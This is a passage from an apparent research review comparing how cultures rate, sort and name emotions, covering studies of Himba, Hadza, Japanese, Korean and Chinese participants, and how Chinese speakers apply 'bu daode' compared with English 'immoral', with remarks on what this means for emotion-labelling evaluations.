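The psychologist Charles Osgood organised the largest project of this sort in the mid-twentieth century. *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) reanalyses the surviving data. Osgood's team worked in 21 communities at first. To avoid imposing English scales, they had local people supply adjectives for 100 familiar concepts, such as "mother" and "thunder", and then pair the adjectives with their opposites to make 50 rating scales. When the researchers analysed the scales from all the communities together, the same three dimensions appeared everywhere: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or powerless)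 and activity (lively or quiet). Evaluation resembles valence, and activity resembles arousal.

In each community, groups of 40 teenage boys then rated 620 concepts on 12 of the local scales. Most of the project's records disappeared after Osgood fell ill, but a computer printout that Heise had bought in a university bookstore in 1978 contained the results for 17 cultures. Each concept has a score between −3 and +3 on each of three dimensions. The distance between two cultures' versions of a concept is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the three dimensions.

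For most concepts, the median distance between cultures was moderate, most often 1.1 to 1.2. That is slightly more than the difference between calling something "slightly good" and "quite good". When Heise created imaginary cultures by shuffling the real scores among the concepts, the distances were larger. He concludes that cultures feel similarly about most concepts. The biggest disagreement was over "wine", for which Germany and Malaysia were 5.0 apart.

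A distance of 1.1 is small when the concepts range from "mother" to "enemy", but not among neighbouring emotions. If grief were 0.8 from regret and 1.2 from anxiety in one population, a shift of 1.1 in another could easily make anxiety the closer of the two. Three scores also capture little of how concepts differ, since two unpleasant, passive and powerless feelings would have almost the same profile even if everyone regarded them as distinct. Comparison with shuffled data is a weak test as well, because passing it requires only that cultures agree more than they would if words had no common meaning.

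The selection of concepts may have hidden some variation. Researchers left out a few concepts they thought too inflammatory for certain cultures, and seven societies never rated "homosexual". The surviving ratings are about 50 years older than Heise's paper and come only from boys, so they can't describe any of these populations today.

The ratings give a good reason not to treat a country as one population. White Americans were slightly closer to Germans (overall distance 32.8) than to Black Americans (33.57). New Delhi and Calcutta were further apart than many pairs of countries, and neither region nor religion explained the pattern. Black Americans rated the emotions "anger", "envy" and "fear" less negatively than Germans did. Heise speculates that this reflects experience of oppression, but his evidence is a single pair of groups, and he made the interpretation after seeing the results.

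### The same videos in English and Japanese

Word ratings don't show whether two populations apply the words to the same events, even if both place "fear" near "anxiety". Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested this by showing people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers chose as many of 34 emotion categories as they liked and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 100. One survey was in English, with participants mostly from North America and Europe. The other was in Japanese and had only 61 participants, who watched an average of 274 videos each.

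For each category, the researchers correlated the English and Japanese ratings across the videos and divided by the highest correlation that disagreement within each group would allow. For example, if two randomly chosen English ratings of disgust correlate at 0.4 and two Japanese ones at 0.3, the maximum is the square root of 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.35. If an English and a Japanese rating correlate at 0.32, the corrected correlation would be about 0.92. A corrected correlation near 1 means that viewers from different groups agree nearly as well as viewers from the same group, even if no two viewers agree closely.

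By this measure, many categories had correlations above 0.9, including amusement, fear, interest and sadness. The researchers also found 21 distinct patterns of feeling that both groups reported, so the groups agreed on much more than which videos were pleasant. The correlation for valence was lower, at 0.74. For arousal it was −0.065, with a standard error of 0.062, which means there was no detectable agreement.

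The high figures for categories are good evidence that English and Japanese speakers connect translated emotion words with similar events, but weaker evidence of how close two categories are to each other. Suppose ratings of two emotions correlate at 0.6 in English, and each correlates at 0.9 with its Japanese counterpart. The two Japanese emotions could then correlate at anything from about −0.26 to almost 1. Such extremes are unlikely in practice, but the two languages could still group emotions differently even with a corrected correlation of 0.9.

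The choice of videos also favoured the categories. The researchers who first collected the videos had searched the internet for phrases and situations related to the same 34 emotions, so many clips were probably clear examples of a single emotion. People would be more likely to disagree about ordinary messages that express several feelings weakly.

### Whether arousal is universal

The arousal result counts against the view that cultures share valence and arousal even where their emotion categories differ. Lindquist called valence and activation "common psycho-physiological dimensions shared by all humans" in *The Meaning of Emotion*, a press statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History on the study of language families. But Cowen and colleagues found that specific categories matched best, valence came second and arousal didn't match at all. They conclude that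 valence and arousal are higher-order judgements that depend more on culture.

Ordinary rating habits, such as avoiding the ends of the nine-point scale, have little effect on correlations, so they can't explain a correlation near zero. For the correlation to be that low, the two groups must order the videos differently.

The small number of ratings is a more serious concern. There were only 2,802 English and 1,797 Japanese ratings of valence and arousal, compared with 36,606 and 14,856 responses for the categories. Japanese viewers gave fewer than one arousal rating per video on average. At most 898 videos can have had the two Japanese ratings needed to estimate how much Japanese viewers agreed with one another, so the correction for disagreement within the group is uncertain. But the valence ratings came from the same small surveys and still reached 0.74, so sparse data alone probably didn't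 hide strong agreement about arousal.

The difference in tasks is another possible explanation. Arousal was a property of words such as "anger" in the language-family study, but of the viewer's own reaction in the video study. English and Japanese speakers could agree that anger is more active than boredom, as they did on the 1997 map, and still find different videos exciting.

That distinction only partly reconciles the results. If both groups feel fear at some videos and boredom at others, and both think of fear as more activated than boredom, their arousal ratings should agree at least somewhat. The most likely explanation is that the English and Japanese scales measured different things, even though bilingual researchers took care over the translation. One scale might have suggested agitation and the other interest or alertness. To find out, researchers would need to ask a larger sample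 of Japanese viewers how they understood the question, and have the same people rate both the videos and the emotion words.

Work on Japanese and Korean suggests that speakers of both languages may distinguish emotions by arousal, but that it may matter more to Koreans. Park, Kikutani and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean*, asked 63 Japanese and 64 Korean students to sort 30 emotion words from their own language into three, six, eleven and fourteen groups. Two words counted as more similar if a student kept them together when making many small groups. Multidimensional scaling produced dimensions of valence, arousal and social engagement in both languages. Valence was the most important in both, but the Japanese students gave social engagement priority over arousal, while the Koreans were more sensitive to arousal. The two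 word lists differed, so some of this contrast may come from the words rather than from differences between the students.

The video study gives developers reason to check whether valence and arousal scores are neutral across cultures before using them to replace disputed labels. A model that accurately predicts American arousal ratings could be no better than chance at predicting Japanese ones, and its score would not show which group's ratings had been used as the correct answers.

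### Frustration and the features of an emotion

Two or three dimensions can't capture everything that distinguishes one feeling from another. Sadness and anger, for instance, may be close in both valence and arousal. Toivonen and colleagues note that earlier researchers added a dimension of potency or control partly to separate them. Anger comes with a feeling of being able to act on the situation that sadness generally lacks.

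In the GRID method, participants rate how well each of 144 features applies to an emotion word. These ratings form a profile of the word, which researchers can compare with the profiles of other words in the same language or in another. Park and colleagues report that GRID research has found four dimensions, and they list valence, arousal, control and novelty as the ones that recent models propose.

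Some of the features are physical, such as showing tears, frowning, feeling hot and speaking more slowly. *Affective Robotics* describes how Anna Ogarkova and colleagues used ratings of such features to compare *toska*, a Russian word for a kind of anguish or longing, with sadness, anxiety and fear. Its profile was closest to sadness. A bilingual dictionary might list all three as translations without indicating which is best.

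English, French and Spanish use nearly the same word for "frustration", but Soriano and Ogarkova (2025) place the English word near anger and the French and Spanish words nearer to feelings of low power. This difference lies roughly along the dimension that separates anger from sadness. A translator would probably translate French *frustration* as English "frustration" without considering the difference.

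This could affect a test in a way that comparing labels wouldn't detect. For example, a test item might describe a woman who learns that her visa application has failed for the third time. English and French annotators might both label her emotion "frustration", so the answer key would be the same in both languages. But if asked whether she is more likely to complain or give up, the English annotators might expect her to complain and the French annotators might expect her to give up. A model that learned the word mainly from English would then choose the same label as the French annotators but predict the wrong behavior by their answer key.

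The 144 features used in feature ratings need translation too, and a mistranslated feature would distort every profile that includes it. Park and colleagues add that any list of features directs participants' attention to those features, so the ratings will miss any difference the list doesn't cover. They chose a grouping task for that reason.

People from very different places describe the bodily symptoms and expressions of emotions in similar ways. *Affective Robotics* cites research in which people from 37 countries recalled emotional events and described their reactions. Joy typically went with warmth and turning towards others, and sadness with cold and turning away. The profiles of seven emotions had much in common across the countries. So GRID's finding about "frustration" is compatible with wide agreement on what anger and sadness are like, since the disagreement is over which of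 them the word resembles.

### Why ratings show more agreement than shared words

These results appear to contradict the study of 2,474 languages, where average agreement between language families on emotion was only slightly better than chance. Several differences in method help explain the gap.

The rating studies cover a few large societies with universities, mass media and internet access. Even Osgood's 17 cultures included no small group of hunter-gatherers. *What We Can Learn About Emotion by Talking With the Hadza* (Hoemann, 2023) compared accounts of events from the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, with accounts from North Carolina. The American descriptions mostly fitted the assumptions of Western psychological theory, while the Hadza emphasised actions, bodily sensations, immediate needs and what other people were going through. The Hadza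 may not use emotion words mainly to sort inner feelings, in which case asking them how similar two feelings are would be an odd question.

Many of the participants were students, who tend to be young and well educated, and those in Japan and Korea have usually studied some English. Bilinguals' judgements lie between those of their two languages, so this probably raises agreement. The English–Korean comparison is an exception, since its participants were about 40 on average. It also found an imperfect match, but age may not be the reason, because it used nearly four times as many terms as the 1997 study.

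Translation is probably the biggest influence on the results. Researchers usually start with English words, look for the closest counterparts, and often drop words that have none. Park and colleagues object that this excludes concepts such as Korean *han*, a form of resentment, and so conceals variation. Poor translation sometimes exaggerates differences instead, as a bad match for "shame" did between Japanese and English. But keeping only translatable words will tend to favour agreement overall. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) instead uses terms that people in Brazil, the United States and South Korea produced themselves for the feelings in music. It also cites earlier research in which listeners from different cultures agreed on which music was "sad" or "cheerful" but interpreted "dreamy" and "love" differently.

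Finally, two populations' similarity ratings can correlate highly even if the populations group concepts differently. Suppose one population rates the similarity of grief and regret at 60, grief and anxiety at 55, and grief and joy at 5, while a second gives 55, 60 and 5. The ratings correlate at 0.99 because both populations consider grief and joy very different. Yet the concept closest to grief is regret in the first population and anxiety in the second, so an algorithm that must put grief in one community could easily group it differently for each. Kwon and colleagues found that English and Korean speakers agreed most on pairs that both considered very different or only moderately alike. Agreement on such pairs can keep the correlation for a whole matrix high even when the populations differ on which concepts are closest.

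Either number may be the right guide, depending on how an evaluation is scored. If a model gets partial credit for choosing a similar emotion, a correlation of 0.72 or more suggests that most scores would stay about the same with a different population. If only one label is accepted and the other options are all similar emotions, the score depends on comparisons that populations can disagree on even when the overall correlation is high. An evaluator could check for this by recalculating the correlation using only the pairs that appear together as answer options.

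## What people do when they sort expressions without labels

Word lists and similarity ratings start from words researchers chose, so they can't show which distinctions people would make unprompted. Free sorting comes closer, because people put items into as many piles as they like, without being given categories. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) used free sorting to compare Americans with the Himba, herders in north-western Namibia who have little contact with outsiders.

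People sorted photographs of faces, so their piles depend on how they read expressions as well as on how they group emotions. Someone may distinguish anger from sadness and still not see either in a stranger's posed expression.

### Thirty-six photographs

Six African American men and women each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral expression. The researchers gave the 36 photographs to 54 Himba participants and to 68 people they recruited at the Boston Museum of Science, one of whom they later dropped because of a recording error. About half of each group sorted freely and were told that everyone in a pile should be feeling the same emotion. The others also heard six emotion words in their own language, repeated after every six photographs.

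The researchers then asked participants what was in each pile. Among those who had sorted freely, Americans used an average of 4.5 specific emotion words, such as "sadness", while Himba participants used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something, with an average of 2.4 compared with 0.8 for the Americans.

### From piles to clusters

To find groupings that many people shared, the researchers counted how many participants put each pair of photographs in the same pile. These counts form a co-occurrence matrix. The researchers treated two photographs as far apart if people seldom put them together. A program then joined the two closest photographs into a cluster and kept joining the closest remaining photographs or clusters, measuring the distance between clusters as the average distance between their members.

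Suppose ten people sort photographs of a pout, a wrinkled nose, a scowl and a smile. Seven put the pout with the wrinkled nose, six put the scowl with the pout, and five put the scowl with the wrinkled nose. Only one person puts the smile with the other three. The distance between two photographs is the share of people who kept them apart. The pout and the wrinkled nose are closest, at 0.3, so they join first. The scowl joins them next, at an average distance of 0.45, and the smile joins last, at 0.9. Stopping at three clusters leaves the scowl on its own, while stopping at two puts it with the pout and the wrinkled nose.

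Gendron and colleagues used six clusters, partly because using fewer made the clusters looser and partly because the photographs showed six expressions. Even the American free sorts didn't fully reproduce the expected categories. Smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces each had their own cluster, but pouting and nose-wrinkling faces shared one. The Himba sorts had clear clusters for smiling and wide-eyed faces and a cluster of mostly neutral faces, but did not separate scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling faces.

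A mixed cluster may mean that Himba participants agreed that scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses belong together, or that each participant divided them differently. An answer key could reflect a shared grouping, but without one there would be no single Himba answer. The Himba clusters were looser than the American ones, which suggests more disagreement between individuals.

The researchers also gave each person a consistency score, the percentage of photographs of an expression that were in piles where that expression was the majority. The Himba averaged 49.6% and the Americans 67.1%. Neither figure is an accuracy rate, because the researchers had no estimate of what random sorting would score. Making more piles can also raise the score, because a photograph alone in its pile counts as consistent. Someone who put each of the 36 photographs in its own pile would score 100%.

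### What the six words changed

Hearing the words made the American clusters clearer. Each of the six now corresponded to one expression, and pouting faces no longer shared a cluster with nose-wrinkling ones. The Himba clusters changed little. Smiling and wide-eyed faces still formed their own clusters, the other unpleasant expressions remained mixed, and more of them fell into the mostly neutral cluster than before. In a separate analysis of distances, however, Himba participants who heard the words placed photographs of the same expression somewhat closer together, especially smiling and neutral ones.

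Across both populations, people who heard the words sorted slightly more consistently than people who didn't, averaging 58.6% against 54.2%, but the difference was not quite significant at the conventional .05 level (*p* = .067). The evidence that words helped Americans more than the Himba comes mainly from comparing cluster diagrams. Different people sorted with and without words, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between the people in each group.

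If the words did help Americans more, the translations may be one reason. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the Herero emotion words could be recent borrowings, just as the colour word *burou* seems to come from German *blau*, "blue". Himba participants rarely used the emotion words when naming their piles, and rarely used words may do little to organise what people see.

### How far the piles reveal Himba concepts

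The photographs showed poses that Western researchers expect for each emotion, and nobody knew whether Himba people make the same faces. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described actions because these poses meant little to them as emotions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether an American set of expressions conveys emotions to the Himba than about how the Himba group anger, sadness and disgust.

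Only one of the six expressions was pleasant. People could have put the smiles together because they recognised happiness, or just because every other face was neutral or unpleasant. Wide-eyed faces might also have stood out because they looked more activated than the rest.

The researchers also concluded that Himba participants sorted by behaviour and Americans partly by emotion. They based this on ratings by 560 people, all in North America, of how much each face showed actions, such as smiling, and emotions, such as happiness. They entered the action ratings into the statistical model first, so anything that both sets of ratings could explain counted as sorting by action. Americans usually see a smiling face as happy, so this probably understated the role of emotion in both groups. The names that participants gave their piles are more direct evidence of a difference, though a single interpreter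 translated the Himba answers.

The results exclude 11 of the original 65 Himba participants. Most dropped out, had trouble with the task or had incomplete records, but the researchers excluded two because they didn't sort by emotion even after a second explanation. The way those two sorted was arguably the kind of evidence the experiment was meant to collect. Leaving them out would, if anything, make the Himba look more like the Americans.

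### The dispute over Himba judgements of sounds

An earlier experiment with the Himba led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009), in *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, played 29 Himba and 25 British listeners short stories about emotional events. After each story, listeners heard two wordless sounds, such as a scream and a laugh, and chose the one the person in the story would make.

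Himba listeners did better than chance for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure. The test statistics imply that they chose the expected sound 64% of the time for anger, 70% for fear and 83% for amusement, where guessing would give 50%. British listeners scored between 86% and 99%. Sauter and colleagues concluded that people everywhere recognise vocal signals of the basic emotions, while most signals of positive emotion are specific to particular cultures.

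Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, first asked 24 Himba and 24 American listeners to say what emotion they heard in sounds made by English speakers, without giving them stories or answers to choose from. The Himba named the expected emotion for laughter 79% of the time, slightly more often than the Americans. They also called screams "fear" fairly often, but they used that word for many other sounds too. For the other seven emotions, they gave the expected answer less than 5% of the time.

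Many Himba listeners first described an action, such as screaming, but this doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers then asked for a feeling, and in the end the Himba mentioned a mental state on 71% of trials and the Americans on 83%. Himba answers matched the expected valence about half the time, so the sounds had some meaning for them.

In a second experiment, 37 other Himba listeners heard stories and chose between two sounds. This time the researchers varied whether the wrong sound differed from the right one in valence, arousal, both or neither. Listeners did reliably better than chance only when the sounds differed in valence alone, choosing correctly 61% of the time. Gendron and colleagues took this to mean that the Himba recognised whether a sound was pleasant, but not which emotion it expressed.

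That explanation doesn't account for one result. Sounds that differed in both valence and arousal should have been at least as easy to tell apart, but listeners didn't score reliably above chance on those trials. The researchers suggest that the difference in arousal may have distracted listeners, or that those particular sounds were harder. Each person also had only four or five trials of each type, and the 61% has a margin of error of about ten points. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest ability to recognise specific emotions.

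Sauter's team replied in *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015). They reanalysed their data and found that Himba listeners could choose the expected sound even when the distractor had the same valence. They also objected that Gendron's team had included positive emotions that the Himba hadn't recognised before, and had not checked that listeners understood the stories. Gendron's team repeated its analysis without the positive emotions and got the same pattern.

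The check on understanding became the main point of dispute. Sauter's team had let listeners replay a story until they could explain the intended emotion in their own words. Gendron's team argued that this could have taught the Himba the categories the experiment was supposed to test. In *Additional aspects of the Sauter et. al (2010) experiment*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a member of Gendron's team, calls the check an unreported extra step. But the 2009 paper does report asking listeners how the person in the story felt. The later reply added that listeners had to give an adequate answer before going on.

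Outside researchers also questioned both teams' work. In *Reply to Gewald* (2010), Sauter and her colleagues rejected the charge that their Himba listeners had probably encountered outsiders' emotional signals before. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study of listeners in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, suggests that schooling, social status and language may explain part of the gap that Gendron's team found in free answers.

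### Agreement about invented sounds

Barrett's group then tested whether the story-and-choice task could produce agreement by itself. In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) chose six emotions with no single-word name in English, including *gigil*, a Filipino word for the urge to squeeze something very cute. They made up a sound for each emotion and copied Sauter's procedure, including the comprehension check and the repeated trials for one emotion at a time.

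Listeners in Tanzania, China and the United States all chose the made-up sounds more often than chance. The results from the Tanzanian listeners, 55 Hadza hunter-gatherers, were about 188 times more likely if they were doing better than chance than if they were guessing. But when 19 of them had described the sounds in their own words beforehand, they had agreed little about what any sound expressed.

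This is good evidence that a score above chance doesn't establish a universal emotion, but weaker evidence that the task explains all of Sauter's results. The Hadza averages were only 57% or 58% for three of the six emotions, while the Himba scored at least 64% for each of the six they recognised. The comparison is rough because the listeners and sounds were different, but real laughs and screams may well carry information that the invented sounds lacked.

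Hoemann and colleagues also didn't test the parts of the procedure separately, so they can't say how much of the agreement came from the stories, the repetition or the check. The check may have mattered a lot for *lajja*, an Indian concept of playful shame, because many Hadza listeners failed it after describing the feeling as unpleasant, leaving only 12 in the analysis. Randomly assigning listeners to versions with and without the check would directly test the main criticism of Sauter's experiment.

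### The same faces with and without choices

The two methods are easier to compare for faces, because researchers used both in the same Hadza camps. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues first asked 43 Hadza and 45 American participants what the person in each of six photographs was feeling. Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. About half of the Hadza answers mentioned an action, compared with 6% of the American ones.

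In the second task, participants heard a short story that included an emotion word and chose between two faces. The researchers again varied how the wrong face differed from the right one. The last column of the table shows scores after the standard correction for guessing, (*p* − 0.5) / 0.5, which turns 50% into zero and leaves 100% unchanged.

| How the wrong face differed | Americans | Hadza | Hadza, corrected for guessing |
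|---|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | 90% | 80% | 61% |
| Valence only | 87% | 77% | 54% |
| Arousal only | 83% | 62% | 24% |
| Neither | 87% | 64% | 28% |

The Hadza appear to agree with the Americans on most faces when the wrong face is easy to rule out, but most of that agreement disappears when valence doesn't help them choose. On trials where the two faces differed in neither valence nor arousal, the right answer was always a scowling, nose-wrinkling or wide-eyed gasping face. The corrected score on these trials was 28%, barely above the 25% who had freely given the expected emotion for those three faces.

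The averages were similar, but results varied widely from face to face. When people answered in their own words, 67% called the scowl angry, but many used the same word for other faces, so "anger" did not help them much when they had to choose between two faces. Only 7% called the gasping face afraid, but 72% chose it to match a story about fear.

Recognition of fear is the best evidence here for some agreement across cultures. Even Hadza participants with no schooling and little Swahili chose the gasping face an estimated 65% of the time, which is reliably above chance. Gendron and colleagues discount this because the free answers didn't show it. That seems hasty, since people may recognise an expression without readily naming it. But choosing the gasping face doesn't prove that participants saw fear in it. Someone who hears about a danger might pick the wide-eyed face because a person in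 danger needs to look.

Research in other small societies has also produced mixed results. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments published since 2008. Four support universal recognition, and the other seven find substantial variation. In three of those four, people chose from a set of answers. Barrett and Gendron (2016) discuss research in a remote part of Bhutan, where people perceived sadness, disgust, fear and several other emotions similarly to Westerners. So the Himba and Hadza results can't represent all small societies.

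### What a fixed set of answers hides

Giving people a set of labels can make them agree where their free answers would not. After a story about anger, a listener who has to choose between a shout and a laugh can pick the shout just by ruling out the laugh. The answer matches the key, but it doesn't show that the listener would distinguish an angry shout from a fearful one. If annotators for an emotion evaluation choose from a list like this, their agreement may depend as much on the alternatives as on the concepts they share.

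Free answers can err in the other direction. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, so Hadza participants may have had fewer ready names for what they saw. The researchers also used word groups based on American usage to decide which answers counted as synonyms. Sorting requires less vocabulary, but the Himba participants still had to accept that faces should be grouped by emotion.

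For the pouting face, 18 of the 43 Hadza participants described the person as crying and only five as sad. If they had been given a list of six emotions, many of the 18 might have chosen "sadness". The record would then have shown agreement with the Americans, but not that they had first described what the person was doing.

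## Which acts people call immoral in Chinese and in English

The acts a moral word covers can differ between languages, as can the feelings an emotion word covers. To study how people use the word "immoral", the prototype method asks them for examples. A researcher who instead starts with a definition, perhaps causing unjustified harm, learns how people apply that definition but not how they use the word themselves. The method draws on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who proposed in the 1970s that people often judge whether something belongs to a category by its likeness to typical members rather than by a definition. English speakers asked to name a bird will usually think of a sparrow long before a penguin, so sparrows are presumably nearer the centre of their concept.

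### The first examples that came to mind

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) used this method with 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing. Students completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English in Vancouver and Melbourne, and in Chinese in the other cities. The Chinese version translated "immoral" as *mei daode*, a close variant of the standard translation, *bu daode*. The researchers sorted the 1,259 examples into 46 categories.

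Stealing was the most common example in both Western cities, at 18% in Vancouver and 14% in Melbourne. Killing made up 8% of examples in Vancouver and 4% in Melbourne. In Shanghai, the most common examples were littering (8%) and spitting on the street (7%). Western students hardly ever mentioned spitting. In Beijing, the most common examples included being unfilial, betraying others, and breaking laws or rules of public civility, at 6% each. Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, recalls that killing came up only once among more than 600 mainland examples.

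The frequencies of the 46 categories correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne but only 0.46 between Shanghai and Beijing. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that what counts as uncivilised depends on the social setting, so it varies more between cities than what counts as very harmful. Chance may also partly explain the low correlation. No category made up more than 8% of the mainland answers, so a few students with unusual answers could have changed the order of the categories.

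An act can belong to the concept even if it doesn't come to mind, just as penguins are birds even if people don't think of them as examples. The researchers had to ask mainland students about killing to find out whether they would exclude it.

### The same 26 acts for everyone

In the second study, 480 other students classified 26 acts, chosen from the most common examples in each city. The options were "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". The table shows how many chose "immoral" for some of the acts.

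| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing | φ, West and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spitting on the street | 11% | 42% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% | 0.48 |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% | 0.42 |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% | 0.40 |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% | 0.28 |
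| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% | 0.04 |

Across the 26 acts, the share of students who chose "immoral" differed between the Western and Beijing groups by an average of 26 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 15 acts. The average effect size φ, which is the correlation between a student's group and their choice, was 0.27. A φ of 0 means "immoral" was equally popular in both groups, and a φ of 1 means everyone in one group chose it and nobody in the other did.

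More Beijing students called spitting immoral than called killing immoral. But the 58% who didn't call killing immoral all still considered it wrong, choosing the answer "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Hong Kong students usually fell between the other two groups, though they were the most likely to call casual sex immoral. The three groups nearly agreed on adultery.

### Harm and incivility

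Chinese participants might still have been thinking of harm. Litter affects thousands of people, so they could have considered it more harmful than an injury to one person. The third study therefore asked 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese to classify the same acts and then to rate how harmful and how uncivilised each one was, on six-point scales. (The paper's own tests include slightly more people, about 460.)

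For each participant, the researchers took the average harm rating of the acts that person called immoral and subtracted the average for the acts that person called wrong but not immoral. They did the same with incivility ratings. A large gap means that harm or incivility separates the two kinds of act well.

| Gap between "immoral" and merely "wrong" acts | Americans | Mainland Chinese |
|---|---|---|
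| Harmfulness | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| Incivility | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Americans and Chinese people both considered the acts they called immoral more harmful and less civilised than other wrongs. Harm better predicted which acts Americans called immoral, while incivility was the better predictor for Chinese people. The harm gap and the incivility gap between immoral acts and other wrongs differed by 0.93 standard deviations among Americans and by 0.41 among Chinese people.

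The pattern was stronger when the researchers compared acts instead of people. The share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harm rating and 0.75 with its incivility rating. Among the Chinese, the correlations were 0.27 for harm and 0.83 for incivility. The two populations largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. Killing scored 5.97 out of 6 for harm among Americans and 5.86 among the Chinese. So the Chinese participants recognized the harm in killing, and they could call spitting immoral without seeing hidden harm in it.

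The finding about incivility is harder to interpret. Participants chose their labels before giving the ratings, so calling an act immoral may have influenced how uncivilised they rated it. And if the Chinese words for "immoral" and "uncivilised" are close in meaning, a correlation of 0.83 may show only that people give similar answers to similar questions.

### Whether *bu daode* means "immoral"

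The results differed so much that Buchtel wondered whether the team had chosen the wrong translation, since Chinese might have another word that covers murder and theft but not spitting.

The team checked the translation with 47 bilingual Chinese students at a university in Hong Kong. Sixteen translated "immoral" without being given options, and 15 of them wrote *bu daode*, while the other wrote a variant of it. The remaining 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all picked *bu daode*. This is good evidence that *bu daode* is the accepted translation, which dictionaries also give, but it doesn't show that people use the two words for the same acts. Students learn standard translations at school, and someone who translates *ænduh* as "grief" without hesitation may still use *ænduh* for regret.

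The Hong Kong answers in the first study are more informative, because students there saw the same written Chinese question as those in Shanghai and Beijing but gave examples closer to the Western ones. Their category frequencies correlated at 0.40 with Vancouver's and 0.58 with Melbourne's, but at only 0.15 with Shanghai's and 0.22 with Beijing's, and neither mainland correlation was reliably above zero. If the Chinese word alone had produced the results, Hong Kong's answers should have resembled the mainland's. Buchtel and colleagues attribute the difference to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage, including its moral education. That seems right but incomplete, because *daode* may have taken on a different sense in a city where many people also use English. The comparison shows that speakers who share a written word can apply it differently, but not whether their concepts of immorality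 differ or only their use of the word.

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) compared pairs of words within each language. About 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania listed at least five acts that were either "immoral" or "uncultured" (*bu wenming* in Chinese), with a different group for each word.

Of the 60 Americans who listed immoral acts, 82% named killing, but only one of the 57 Chinese did. Being loud, littering and spitting were the three most common examples of both "immoral" and "uncultured" acts in Chinese, and seven acts appeared in the top ten for both words. In English, only stealing appeared in both top tens, and the most common "uncultured" acts were swearing, farting and picking one's nose. Lithuanian had three acts in both lists, so the separation between the two words isn't unique to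 English.

The size of the contrast depends partly on the choice of "uncultured", which is an odd English word for spitting or jumping a queue. "Uncivilised" or "inconsiderate" might have shared more examples with "immoral". The researchers also compared the share of people who named each of 39 acts as immoral with the share who named it as uncultured. The median difference was 1.75 percentage points in China and 6.67 in the United States. But 11 of the acts went unnamed under either word in the Chinese data, compared with seven in the American data, and each of these counted as perfect agreement between the two words. The overlap in the top tens is therefore the clearer result.

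Dranseika and colleagues then compared two other Chinese terms with "immoral". *Bu lunli*, roughly "unethical", brought to mind insults, fighting, spitting, unfilial conduct and adultery, and shared only two of its ten most common acts with the American list. *Bu hefa*, "illegal", shared four: stealing, rape, killing and cheating. It matched the American examples of immorality most closely, although it is not a usual translation of "immoral". English speakers seem to group under one word what Mandarin speakers divide among separate words for public manners, personal relationships and crime.

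None of the translations anyone has tried would have removed the difference. Dranseika and colleagues are sure only that *daode* and "morality" differ as words, though they argue that lists of examples also reveal concepts. Some later work supports them. Buchtel describes research in which Americans and Chinese explained why various acts were wrong, as if to a child. Americans repeatedly cited harm, and even described disgusting acts as harming oneself. Chinese participants talked about character, such as being disrespectful or lacking sympathy. Hong Kong participants most often gave disrespect as the reason even for typically harmful acts. These answers don't depend on how anyone translates "immoral", so the difference probably isn't confined to one word.

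### Worse than immoral

People can agree that killing is far worse than spitting and still disagree about which to call immoral. Similarly, few English speakers would call a murderer "rude", though they consider murder much worse than queue-jumping. Buchtel thinks *bu daode*, usually translated as "immoral", is limited in the same way. Her Chinese participants regarded violent crime as extremely wrong but too extreme for the word, perhaps because China has historically left such acts to the law and treated morality as the cultivation of character.

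This explanation fits the answers of the 58% in Beijing and the near-identical harm ratings for killing. None of the three studies asked participants directly which of two acts is worse, so the agreement on overall seriousness is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Buchtel and colleagues note that China punishes murder with death, and they find it hard to believe that people would shun a murderer less than someone who spits.

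In other respects, *daode* may work much like "moral". Buchtel and colleagues cite research that used the same translation and found that people's moral conviction predicted their support for social ostracism similarly in China and the United States. Two populations could therefore have much the same idea of a moral matter but apply it to different acts.

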